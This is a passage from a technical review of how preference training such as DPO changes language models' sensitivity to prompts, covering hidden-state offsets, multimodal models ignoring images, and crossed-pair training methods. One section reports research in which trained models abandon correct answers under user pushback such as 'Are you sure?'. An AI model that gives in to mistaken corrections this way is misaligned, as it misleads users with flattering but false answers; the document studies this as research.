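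If α equals β, training squares the odds between any two responses. A reference model that has memorised the horse answer might give it odds of 3 to 1 under the Monday riddle, and training would raise them to 9 to 1. The same would happen to the counting answer if the reference model favoured it by 3 to 1 instead. Preference training could amplify a memorised error in this way. Reward models that favour confident wording would add to the overconfidence.

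### A hidden shift common to all prompts

*ECHO* is mainly about a side effect of preference training on a model's hidden states. At each position in a text, the model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that its output layer turns into a score for every possible next token. Li and colleagues compared these states before and after training and found that training had moved them all in nearly the same direction. They call the average movement the common-mode offset.

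The offset is shared across prompts. Li and colleagues calculated it separately for 900 rejected responses and compared each result with the overall average. In all six training runs they checked, the median cosine similarity was above 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The offsets for preferred and rejected responses were also similar to each other, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

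If h is the original hidden state, b the offset and W the output layer, the new token scores are

$$W(h + b) = Wh + Wb$$

The term Wb is the same under every prompt. It raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others, much like a prompt-independent reward built into the policy. If it raises token A's score by 3 points relative to token B's, it changes which one scores higher only where the original model scored B higher by less than 3 points. Two prompts that used to produce different tokens may therefore now produce the same one, even though the model still scores the tokens differently under each prompt.

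The training loss does little to prevent this, because the offset shifts the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by similar amounts. In the four collapsing runs that Li and colleagues examined, the offset lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both preferred and rejected responses, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. The models could therefore rank responses well even as the text they generated broke down. Of 17 base models, 14 eventually collapsed, in most cases onto a single token.

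To test whether the offset caused the collapse, the researchers added it to an untrained base model. The same token then dominated the output for every held-out prompt, whereas random shifts of the same size did not have this effect. When they subtracted half of the offset's contribution to the token scores in a collapsed model, the share of degenerate responses to 60 held-out prompts fell from 100% to zero.

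The offset is still only a candidate explanation for insensitivity to edits. Li and colleagues studied collapse, not edited prompts. The collapses occurred mostly with a loss that keeps widening the gap between the two responses until it reaches about 42 in log-probability per token. Standard DPO largely stops widening it at about 0.3. On the same data, standard DPO produced an offset a sixth as large (14 against 84), and the model did not collapse even with three times as much training. Supervised training without any ranking also produced a shared offset, of size 56 in one run. A direct test would subtract the offset from a DPO-trained model and check whether the model then gave old answers less often after edits that change the prompt's meaning.

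### Requests for brevity and pushback from users

Training can also make one kind of instruction less effective. Han (2026), in *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, made three versions of a small Qwen model by supervised training on the same requests with different answers. One version learned to answer proportionately, another to avoid giving too little, and the third to give only the minimum. When users asked for an answer that stayed within the current request, answers from the version trained to avoid giving too little averaged 40 Chinese characters, compared with 22 from the proportionate version. The difference was smaller, and possibly due to chance, when users asked for no extra help.

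SFT produced all three versions, so preference training did not cause this difference. Han then tried further training in stages, testing each condition on only 12 prompts. More supervised training towards fuller answers raised the proportionate version's average length to 97 characters, while preference training in the same direction raised it to 47. Han describes the preference-training evidence as supportive while "leaving the primary source of the phenomenon open", and notes that the training answers also differed in length.

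Preference training towards minimal answers shortened the fuller version's responses from 40 characters to 13. After this training, the model also averaged 12 characters under a neutral prompt, so it had become brief in general. The shorter responses therefore do not show that it had become more responsive to requests for brevity.

Preference training can also have the opposite effect and make a model too responsive to pushback from users. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, chose 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. For OLMo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same through the later reinforcement learning.

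Blank and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, which most before-and-after studies lack. In one part of the OLMo 3 preference data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred response and a much smaller one wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to pushback. Training on these pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as preferred, the rate was 0.6%. The prompts and responses were identical in both runs, so the direction of the preference must have caused the difference.

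Across 15 training runs using responses written by different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates strongly predicted the trained model's rate. Six other preference-training methods had effects at least as large as DPO's, while supervised training on the preferred responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. But the effect depends on the data. In the official version of Tulu 3, which drew responses from a varied pool of models, the rate fell slightly during DPO, but it more than doubled when the researchers replaced those responses with ones from the large and small Qwen models.

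This is the opposite of prompt insensitivity, because the model reacts to a challenge that does not change the correct answer. Every challenged answer was correct, so the test does not show whether the model became better or worse at telling justified corrections from unjustified ones.

### A general loss or a shift

Other results from the same studies also contradict a general loss of sensitivity. Kirk and colleagues tested instruction-following models on unfamiliar prompts with several steps, which often built on one another. RLHF models handled the change from familiar prompts much better than SFT models did. Sorensen and colleagues gave models only a description of what to produce and used a program to check whether the output fitted it. Finished models produced valid outputs more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 20% for base models. But they often adapted less well than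 base models to examples of an individual's answers.

These findings fit a shift in what models respond to better than a general loss of sensitivity. Later training seems to make models respond more to explicit instructions, and it can make them respond less to examples that conflict with what they would otherwise predict. It can also make them more or less responsive to pushback, depending on which responses developers label as preferred. Only the pushback experiments firmly link such a change to preference training, and none of these studies compared the same model before and after that stage on prompt edits that reverse the correct answer.

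The pushback results suggest that a model's sensitivity to a detail of the prompt does not depend only on whether that detail decided the winner in its preference data. Only 11 examples in the OLMo 3 preference data (0.004%) contained a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in to a mistaken one. Preferred responses also agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. The trained model still learned to give in to mistaken corrections, because of a general difference between the sources of the preferred and rejected responses. Searching preference data for missing or one-sided examples may therefore fail to predict which changes in a prompt the trained model will respond to.

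## Training experiments with images: when the model ignores the picture

Most of the comparisons so far used models that other developers had already trained. Models that answer questions about pictures suit controlled training experiments because researchers can delete or replace the picture without changing the question or either response.

### Preference training without the pictures

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs of responses to questions about pictures. They then repeated the training with every picture removed. On MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers to questions about 96 pictures, the model trained without pictures did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

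Wang and colleagues call this problem unconditional preference. The model learns which response wins, but not how that depends on the picture. The data may have made it easy to ignore the picture, because the responses came from 12 different models and the winner of a pair may often have been clearer or more complete whatever the picture showed.

The experiment shows only that the pictures in the preference data added nothing that this benchmark could detect. It does not show that DPO made Bunny use pictures less than before. On questions that contain a false claim about the picture, DPO raised Bunny's score from 0.83 to 1.50 out of 6.

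### A loss that compares pictures

The proposed remedy, mDPO, keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds two terms. The first is an image-side loss, which holds the response fixed and compares two pictures:

$$L_{image} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

Here q is the question, m_w the original picture and m_l a degraded copy. The prompt-free reward of y_w cancels, so the model can lower this loss only by responding to the picture. Wang and colleagues make the degraded copy by random cropping. Their best setting is a crop of 0–20%, but they don't make clear whether this is the share removed or kept.

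They include a partition term in their definition of DPO's reward but leave it out of the image-side loss without comment, although it does not cancel there. Deng and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this omission. Models trained on image-side comparisons scored 1.97 points below those trained with ordinary DPO when the wrong pictures were synthetic, and 0.56 points below when they were edited copies. The missing term may explain only part of these gaps, since the two methods also compare different things.

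The second added term is an anchor on the preferred response:

$$L_{anchor} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \delta\right)$$

With δ at its default of zero, this anchor term pushes the preferred response to become more likely than it was under the reference model. The image-side loss cannot do this by itself, because it falls by the same amount whether the response's probability doubles under the right picture and halves under the cropped one, or halves under the right picture and drops to an eighth of its former value under the cropped one. The anchor penalises the second outcome.

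The table gives results for Bunny and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. A hallucination is a claim that the picture does not support. The last column gives the share of picture descriptions in the Object HalBench benchmark that mention an object not in the picture.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | MMHalBench answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
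| Bunny, before preference training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny, DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| Bunny, DPO and image-side loss | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Bunny, mDPO (all three terms) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, before preference training | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

For Bunny, the image-side loss alone raised the MMHalBench score by 0.22 and the anchor alone by 0.08, but together they raised it by 0.68. This fits the idea that the image-side loss works best when the model cannot satisfy it by making good responses less likely. Human experts rated Bunny's answers after mDPO training as good as or better than its answers after DPO training in 89% of cases.

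Half of the 0.68 came from one of the benchmark's eight question types, in which the question makes a false claim about the picture. The score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17. They are the closest to the Monday riddle, because the wording suggests one answer and the picture requires another, but there are only about a dozen of them. Some of the fall in hallucination may also come from the model describing pictures more cautiously. On AMBER, another benchmark, Bunny mentioned 67% of the objects in the pictures after mDPO, compared with 74% after DPO.

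### Mixed results in later trials

Other researchers have since compared mDPO with plain DPO, with mixed results. Deng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on two datasets each, and mDPO scored higher than DPO in all four cases, by between 0.16 and 1.62 points on an average of five benchmarks. Liu and colleagues found a trade-off. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 80.6% of AMBER's factual questions correctly after mDPO, compared with 71.3% after DPO, but it mentioned absent objects in 19.9% of its descriptions after mDPO, compared with 12.9% after DPO. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern.

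The least favourable results come from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, where mDPO did worse than DPO on average for all three models tested. With LLaVA-1.5, DPO reduced the hallucination rate on MMHalBench from 51% to 38%, while mDPO reduced it only to 50%. The comparison may be unfair to mDPO, because Li and colleagues ran it with its original β of 0.1 but used 0.5 for their own method, which did worse at 0.1.

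Another possible explanation is the training data. Li and colleagues used pairs based on detailed human feedback about individual segments of a response. If two responses differ mainly in a fact that can only be checked against the picture, the model already has to use the picture to learn which one is preferred, even with plain DPO. Unconditional preference would then be a fault of particular datasets, and adding an image-side loss would help less.

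### Several wrong pictures at once

Li and colleagues' own method compares the right picture with several wrong ones. One wrong picture teaches only one kind of difference: a model that learns to reject a green apple may still accept a pear. Let s_w be the implicit reward of the preferred response under the right picture, again without the partition term, and s_1 to s_N its implicit rewards under N wrong pictures. The image-side loss becomes

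$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}}$$

With one wrong picture, this is the same as mDPO's image-side loss. With three, the fraction starts at a quarter instead of a half, and the loss falls fastest when the model lowers the response's reward under the wrong picture that currently gives it the highest reward.

The wrong pictures are ordinary photographs from a large public collection. A second network, trained on the differences between right and wrong pictures, helps choose three that differ in varied ways from the original and from one another. The full method did better than DPO on average for all three models. On MMHalBench, the hallucination rate fell from 37.5% to 32.3% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 18.8% to 13.5% for the smaller of two Qwen models, and stayed at 11.5% for the larger one.

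The choice of pictures seems to matter more than their number. With three random photographs, both Qwen models did worse on average than with plain DPO, and LLaVA-1.5 did only slightly better. Using five selected pictures instead of three gave no further improvement and lowered accuracy on one benchmark. Even the selected photographs provide only a coarse contrast with the original. For a picture of a fruit cake, they include other cakes and a plate of sandwiches, and a model can reject the sandwiches without checking any detail of the cake.

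### Charts edited so that the answer changes

Charts allow a much finer contrast, because a program draws them and a small change to its code can change the correct answer. For example, shortening bar A changes the answer to "Which bar is higher?" from A to B. *Learning More from Less* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ChartCF, a training method built around such edits. The researchers told GPT-5 to rewrite the code for 10,000 charts, changing only what determined the answer. They then kept the 4,000 pairs of charts that looked least alike.

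The training used two losses. The response-side loss is ordinary DPO on the original chart, with the answer to the edited chart as the rejected response. The image-side loss trains the model to give the original answer a higher probability when it sees the original chart than when it sees the edited one. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two benchmarks of real charts.

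| Training | CharXiv | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 61.4% | 83.0% |
| Supervised, 300,000 examples | 67.4% | 85.3% |
| Supervised, the 4,000 original and 4,000 edited charts | 65.1% | 85.2% |
| Response-side loss only | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| Image-side loss only | 67.4% | 83.9% |
| Both losses | 68.9% | 87.0% |

The third and last rows use the same charts and answers. Supervised training paired each chart with its correct answer but did not mark the other chart's answer as wrong. Adding that contrast raised accuracy by 3.9 points on CharXiv and 1.8 on ChartQA. Preference training can therefore teach a model to use a detail of the prompt, provided that the detail determines which answer is preferred.

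The full gain required both losses. With the response-side loss alone, the model did better on CharXiv than after this supervised training, but slightly worse on ChartQA. A small change to the chart would always have made the rejected answer correct, so the model could not rely on style or completeness to reject it. Choosing rejected responses this way is simpler than changing the loss, and avoids the partition problem.

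ChartCF never trains the model to prefer the second answer under the edited chart. Bao and colleagues also tried a loss that does, from *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). On the same 4,000 pairs, it reached 69.3% on CharXiv and 86.4% on ChartQA, compared with 68.4% and 86.0% without the half that treats the edited chart as correct. That half helped only a little here, but both benchmarks grade answers to single charts, so they do not measure how often a model repeats its old answer after an edit.

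### Corrupted pictures and small edits

Wu and colleagues object to cropped and noisy pictures because a model can learn to recognise the damage without checking whether the response fits the picture. Tests of different wrong pictures partly support this objection. Replacing the crop in mDPO with an unrelated picture raised the share of Bunny's descriptions that mentioned absent objects from 27.0% to 40.7%, which suggests that the model learns less when the wrong picture is very easy to tell from the right one. Liu and colleagues found that black pictures and crops a quarter of the original size worked less well than noisy, synthetic or naturally similar pictures. Noise also damages a picture, so its good result is evidence against a simple rule that damaged pictures fail.

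Deng and colleagues compared synthetic pictures with small edits of the originals. The edited pictures scored an average of 94.7 on a standard measure of similarity to their originals, while the synthetic ones scored 72.9. The edits improved the average result for all six training methods on both models, but only by 0.08 to 1.23 points. Plain DPO also improved, by up to 1.11 points, although it never compares pictures. The edited dataset also contained rewritten responses that differed only in the edited detail, and these probably account for some of the improvement.

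An edit can also be too small. In ChartCF, training on the half of the pairs that looked least alike raised CharXiv accuracy to 69.3%, while training on the other half raised it only to 61.8%, barely above the starting point. Altering details irrelevant to the answer also did harm, lowering accuracy from 67.1% to 64.6% when the researchers trained on all 10,000 pairs. The most useful edits therefore seem to be visible to the model and limited to what changes the answer.

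### Model size and amount of data

More preference data improved Bunny when it was trained with mDPO but not with DPO, so extra pairs alone did not stop the model from ignoring the picture. With ChartCF, more data helped only up to a point, because the pairs added later had the subtlest edits.

Weaker models generally gained more. ChartCF raised CharXiv accuracy by 7.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 4.8 for InternVL3.5 and 1.7 for Qwen3-VL, which started with the highest accuracy of the three. These models have similar numbers of parameters, so size alone does not explain the differences. All the models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the results do not show how much the largest current models would gain.

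### Language priors and weak vision

A model that takes images as input may ignore them even before any preference training. It usually combines a language model, trained on large amounts of text, with a vision encoder that turns the picture into numbers the language model can use. Even without the picture, the language model assigns some answers a higher probability than others, and these language priors can outweigh the picture. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) attributes incorrect descriptions of pictures to these priors.

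Wu and colleagues tested this by measuring how likely a model was to produce each of 1,000 captions when given the matching picture, a contradictory picture or no picture. On average, the captions were most likely with no picture and least likely with the matching one. A mismatch between short captions and the model's usual style might explain why any picture made them less likely, but not why the matching picture did so more than the contradictory one. The test came before their own preference training, so that training cannot have caused the result.

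The other rival explanation is a weak vision encoder. If the encoder does not register that one bar is shorter, training the language model cannot recover the difference. ChartCF provides some evidence that this is not the full explanation. Bao and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the language model, so the large gains show that the language model had not been making full use of the encoder's output. The tiny gain from the most similar charts may still reflect the encoder's limits.

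Preference training can also reduce the influence of pictures directly. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL with DPO on 1,834 questions, each with a picture of a passage that supported a false answer. The preferred response always gave the true answer, and the rejected response gave the picture's. After training, the model followed misleading pictures less often. But when the evidence included both text and a picture, training strengthened the model's tendency to favour the text in one of the two input orders. Because the picture was wrong in every training pair, learning to discount all pictures would have lowered the loss as effectively as learning to recognise false ones.

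### How far the results apply to text

We can infer little about text-only models from the size of these effects. A model that ignores a picture loses a whole input, whereas one that misses the change from Friday to Monday still processes the rest of the riddle. Written prompts also need no separate encoder, and the language model has learned to use them throughout its earlier training.

The weakness in the data does apply to text, because the DPO loss treats both pictures and words as parts of the prompt. If the question and the two responses are enough to predict the winner, training can succeed without the rest of the prompt, whether that is a picture or a sentence. Wang and colleagues' experiment without pictures suggests that real preference data can come close to meeting this condition. The chart experiments show that training with the same kind of loss can increase a model's use of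 a small detail when the rejected answer would be right if that detail alone were changed.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help with other prompts that have several parts. To repeat their first experiment in text, researchers could delete one decisive detail from every training prompt, then test whether the resulting model responds less to such details than a model trained on the full prompts. If the two responded equally, the model trained on full prompts would have learned nothing from the comparisons about using those details.

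## Training experiments that reverse the preference when the prompt changes

The chart experiments involved editing a picture so that the rejected answer became correct. Developers can get the same effect in text by rewriting the instructions. Suppose one answer has two bullet points and another has three. A prompt specifying two bullet points and another specifying three then give crossed pairs, in which the preferred answer to each prompt is the rejected answer to the other. A model that ignores the prompt cannot satisfy both preferences.

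Many training methods involve several prompts, but few score the same responses under more than one of them.

### Several prompts without crossed pairs

Some methods use different prompts to produce two responses, but then compare the responses under a single prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, Butcher (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model answer a plain prompt, such as a request for information about the capital of France, and the same prompt with an added instruction, such as "be concise". DPO then treated both answers as responses to the plain prompt, with the concise one preferred. This makes the added style the model's default without human labels. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) also compares responses from contrasting prompts under one prompt. Neither method trains the model on prompts for which the rejected response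 would be better.

One of Butcher's experiments suggests that the trained preference can persist when a prompt asks for the opposite. The original model's summaries of news articles mentioned an average of 4.37 names of people and places. After training on 1,000 pairs that favoured summaries without names, the average fell to 0.20. When Butcher then told the trained model to include everyone's full name, the average rose only to 1.78. There is no exact figure for the original model under this instruction, but Butcher notes that the instruction made little difference because that model already included names. The trained model responded to the instruction, but probably gave fewer than half as many names as it would have before training.

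Butcher also deliberately trained the model to ignore instructions. In one trial, the prompt asked for a pirate-style summary, but the preferred response was plain and the rejected one used pirate language. In the published example, the trained model wrote a plain summary when asked for a pirate one. The same technique, applied to the instruction to include names, cut the average from 1.78 to 0.32. Fixed-prompt pairs can therefore directly cause prompt insensitivity if their labels favour responses that ignore the prompt. Ordinary preference data should rarely do this, since labellers normally prefer responses that follow the prompt.

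Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, do compare responses across prompts. Their method compares each preferred response in a training batch with every rejected response in the batch, including those written for other prompts. A good explanation of photosynthesis might compete with a poor answer about why plants need sunlight. For the preferred response to prompt i and the rejected response to prompt j, the quantity inside the logistic function is

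$$s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{ref}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,j} \mid x_j)}{\pi_{ref}(y_{l,j} \mid x_j)}\right]$$

The weight ω_ij is larger when the two prompts are similar. Each response appears only with its own prompt, so the formula doesn't measure whether it would suit the other prompt. The partition terms of the two prompts don't cancel, but Yin and colleagues assume they are almost equal for similar prompts and rely on low weights to limit the error for dissimilar ones.

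After this training, a GPT-4 judge preferred a Mistral model's replies to the dataset's own preferred replies 78.5% of the time, compared with 72.3% after DPO. Giving every comparison the same weight, regardless of how similar the prompts were, reduced the figure to 68.4%. But better replies overall do not show that the model had become more sensitive to small differences between prompts. The method does not create crossed pairs, though if a batch happened to contain them for the Friday and Monday riddles, it would compare the horse answer under one riddle with the same answer under the other.

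### Matched and mismatched groups

IOPO, whose four-term comparison appeared earlier, creates crossed pairs deliberately. Zhang and colleagues start with an instruction x1 that lists several requirements, and a response y1 that meets them all. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model then does the rest of the work:

1. It adds, deletes or revises requirements so that y1 no longer complies. The result is a second instruction, x2.
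2. It writes a response y2 to x2.
3. It grades y2 on how well it meets the requirements, and the researchers keep only responses with full marks.
4. It checks whether the four combinations of instruction and response make sense.

The matched group consists of y1 under x1 and y2 under x2, and the mismatched group of y2 under x1 and y1 under x2. IOPO adds up the implicit rewards in each group and trains the model to give the matched group the higher total. Let m1 be the margin of y1 over y2 under x1, and m2 the margin of y2 over y1 under x2. The loss is then

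$$L_{IOPO} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m_1 + m_2)\big]$$

Zhang and colleagues write the sum m1 + m2 as a mixture of comparisons between responses and comparisons between prompts. This is still the four-term comparison, so a large margin under one instruction can make up for a wrong ranking under the other.

The data also have a weakness. The researchers made about a third of the edits by deleting a requirement, which normally cannot make a compliant response break the instruction. Unless the final check removed these cases, y1 may still have been a good response to x2.

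The table shows the average of eight scores from four instruction-following tests. The third and fourth rows are for models trained on the crossed data with only part of the IOPO loss.

| Training | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Crossed pairs, comparing responses only | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Crossed pairs, comparing prompts only | 64.6 | 70.7 |
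| Crossed pairs, full IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

Comparing only the responses, which amounts to ordinary DPO on crossed pairs, did 1.1 to 1.3 points better than DPO on ordinary pairs. The full IOPO loss added another 1.4 to 1.5 points. The first gain may not come entirely from the crossing, because the rejected responses in the ordinary pairs were deliberately poor answers to the instruction, whereas those in the crossed pairs were good answers to a slightly different one. The crossed data also contained more text.

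The largest improvement came on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses meet requirements such as a word limit. By the strict measure, the Llama model met every requirement in 74.3% of prompts before training, 71.5% after DPO on ordinary pairs and 78.2% after IOPO. DPO on crossed pairs reached 77.9%, so for this model and test the new data accounted for nearly all the improvement. Experiments with other kinds of edit give conflicting results on matched pairs. None of these four tests gives a model both x1 and x2 to check whether its response changes.

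### Changing the instructions to fit the response

IOPO needs a response that meets every requirement, which is harder to obtain when there are more requirements. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the instructions so that an imperfect response meets all of them.

Suppose a prompt has six requirements, A to F. One response meets A, B, C and D, and another meets D, E and F. Ordinary preference training would favour the first because it meets more requirements, but this also rewards breaking E and F. Reverse Preference Optimization replaces E and F with their opposites. If E required fewer than 200 words, the new prompt requires at least 200. The first response now meets all six requirements and the second meets only D, so the gap between them grows from one requirement to five.

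The method then does the same for the second response, by reversing A, B and C in the original prompt. The result is a set of crossed pairs, because each response wins under its own altered prompt and loses under the other's. The two altered prompts differ only in the requirements that one response met and the other did not. The loss is that of DPO with an added target:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(m - \gamma g)\big]$$

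Here m is the DPO margin under the altered prompt, g is the number of requirements on which the responses differ, and γ is 0.05. In the example, g is 5, so a margin of 0.25 gives the same loss that a margin of zero normally would.

Huang and colleagues tested Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) on SysBench, which measures how well a model follows a developer's standing instructions over a conversation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 67.1 after RPO and 62.5 after DPO. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 77.8 after RPO and 70.6 after DPO. The amount of data does not explain the difference. With 5,000 pairs each, the smaller model met all the requirements of 70.9% of instructions after RPO and 66.7% after DPO, and training with 20,000 pairs barely changed the DPO result. Without the added target, RPO still averaged 65.5.

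These gains could come from cleaner labels rather than from showing the same pair under prompts that reverse the preference. The preferred response did at least as well on every requirement in only 63% of pairs made directly from the original responses. Reversing requirements corrects this even if each pair appears under only one altered prompt. Huang and colleagues did not train a model on such data, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

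The reversals were also imperfect. The researchers inspected 500 of them and found that 85.2% were perfect, 4.0% had slight errors, 8.4% were unacceptable and 2.4% involved requirements with no clear opposite. For example, the language model turned "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" into a requirement to end with a full stop, but a reply ending in a question mark breaks both requirements. Some correct reversals are requests that few users would make, such as keeping the topic vague so that users do not understand how the system will rate them.

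### Writing a new prompt for a near miss

A more recent method is to find a prompt that an imperfect response would answer well. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to near misses, which are responses that meet at least half of a prompt's requirements but not all of them. For example, a user might ask for an answer in Chinese with exactly two bullet points and get an accurate Chinese answer with three.

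The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write three responses to each of 2,000 prompts, which produced 2,428 near misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher model, explained which requirements each near miss broke, and the Qwen3 model then tried to correct the response. The researchers kept the 1,443 corrections that met every requirement. Each correction and its near miss form a forward pair, in which the correction is preferred under the original prompt.

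For suitable near misses, the teacher also wrote a synthesised prompt that the response already satisfied. In the example, this prompt would ask for three bullet points. Dropping the limit of two would not be enough, because the correction would then satisfy the prompt just as well. The teacher had to avoid quoting the response or asking for a copy of it. In a separate step, it checked that the near miss fully satisfied the new prompt and that the correction was clearly worse. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed. Each of these gives a reverse pair, in which the near miss is preferred to the correction under the synthesised prompt.

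Training used all 1,725 pairs with the ordinary DPO loss. The method changes only the data, unlike IOPO, which used about twice as much memory as DPO.

### Why false and unsafe responses stay out

Only about one in eight near misses became a candidate for reversal. The teacher excluded responses that contained factual, mathematical or logical errors, invented information, unsafe content or incoherent text, or that left out parts of the task.

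A reverse pair changes the prompt so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one, which is a problem when that response is false or unsafe. Suppose a response states that 7 times 8 is 54. No honest request for the product makes that statement correct, and a prompt that asked for a false answer would teach the model to give one. Similarly, instructions for making a weapon may fully satisfy a request for them, so a reverse pair would train the model to comply. The model should learn to reject such responses whatever the prompt.

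The exclusions also limit what the experiment can show about riddles. The horse answer to the Monday riddle is a logical error, so the teacher might have rejected it even though it correctly answers the Friday riddle. Some responses that answered the wrong question were not excluded. In one case, the prompt asked which country has the world's largest clock, the response described the world's largest country, and the synthesised prompt asked about the largest country. But the preference depended mainly on content in only 8 of the 282 reverse pairs. In most, it depended on format, structure or required words.

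### Rankings under the synthesised prompts

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on 146 new crossed pairs. For each prompt, they checked whether the better response had the higher implicit reward, adjusted for length. The table includes two controls, each with the same number of extra pairs as the full method. One repeated 282 forward pairs. The other used reverse pairs with prompts made by mechanically changing the broken requirements, much as in Reverse Preference Optimization.

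| Training data | Correct under the original prompt | Correct under the synthesised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs, 282 of them repeated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Forward pairs and 282 mechanical reversals | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Forward pairs and 282 synthesised reversals | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The 6.8% is the score of the model trained only on forward pairs. The untrained model cannot be scored on this test because it is the reference model, so all its implicit rewards are zero. The rise from 6.8% to 62.3% is therefore a difference between two trained models.

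A wrong ranking means that training increased the length-adjusted likelihood of the unsuitable response relative to the suitable one. The 6.8% figure therefore means that ordinary DPO on forward pairs had this effect under about 93% of the synthesised prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far that preferences learned from fixed-prompt pairs carry over to prompts where they are wrong.

Forward-only training gave the correction an average margin of 0.540 over the near miss under the original prompts, where it was the better response. Under the synthesised prompts, where it was the worse response, its average margin was still 0.349, so about 65% of the learned preference carried over. The smaller margin shows that the model had learned some distinction between the prompts, but this effect was smaller than the preference for the correction that it had learned under both.

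Adding the reverse pairs reduced the margin under the original prompts to 0.292 and almost eliminated the carry-over. Under the synthesised prompts, the near miss now led by 0.011. On average, training had barely changed the balance between the two responses under these prompts, which is closer to the earlier "no carry-over" case than to a full reversal. Wang and colleagues also do not claim a complete reversal. The model correctly ranked only 75.9% of the 282 reverse pairs, even though it had been trained on them.

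Repeating forward pairs changed nothing, so extra training examples cannot explain the improvement. The comparison with mechanical reversal is less clear because the same procedure produced the test prompts and the full method's training prompts, which may have given that method an advantage.

To check whether the result depended on Gemini's way of writing prompts, the researchers had another teacher model, Kimi K2.6, write and validate a second set of 151 pairs. Under the synthesised prompts, the model ranked 9.3% of pairs correctly after forward-only training and 61.6% with the reverse pairs. The model trained with mechanical reversals ranked 37.1% correctly on a slightly different selection of these pairs. The main result was stable across three training runs on the Gemini set, averaging 8.0% after forward-only training and 65.5% with the reverse pairs.

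In a blind check of 200 test pairs, the majority of three annotators agreed with the label in 99% of cases, preferring the near miss under the synthesised prompt. They judged 91% of the prompts to be natural. The less natural prompts often had long lists of formal requirements, such as exact paragraph counts and forbidden words. The labels therefore seem reliable, but the prompts may not reflect the small changes users make in ordinary conversation.

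### Effects on longer conversations

Carry-over matters more if it harms the responses that a model writes. The table shows two tests of whether it does. IFBench measures how well a model follows unfamiliar requirements, and Multi-IF uses three-turn conversations in eight languages. A third control shuffled the synthesised prompts, so that each reverse pair had a prompt written for a different response.

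| Training data | IFBench | Multi-IF, first turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 33.6 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 69.5 |
| Forward pairs only | 34.4 | 87.2 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| Forward pairs and shuffled reversals | 33.2 | 87.6 | 77.4 | 68.3 |
| Forward pairs and mechanical reversals | 32.6 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 69.3 |
| Forward pairs and synthesised reversals | 35.5 | 87.9 | 79.2 | 70.5 |

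Forward-only training helped on the first turn but hurt later, lowering the third-turn score by 3.3 points. Training with the synthesised reversals beat the untrained model on every turn, though by only about one point on the second and third. Most of the reversals' benefit on later turns therefore came from preventing the harm caused by forward-only training.

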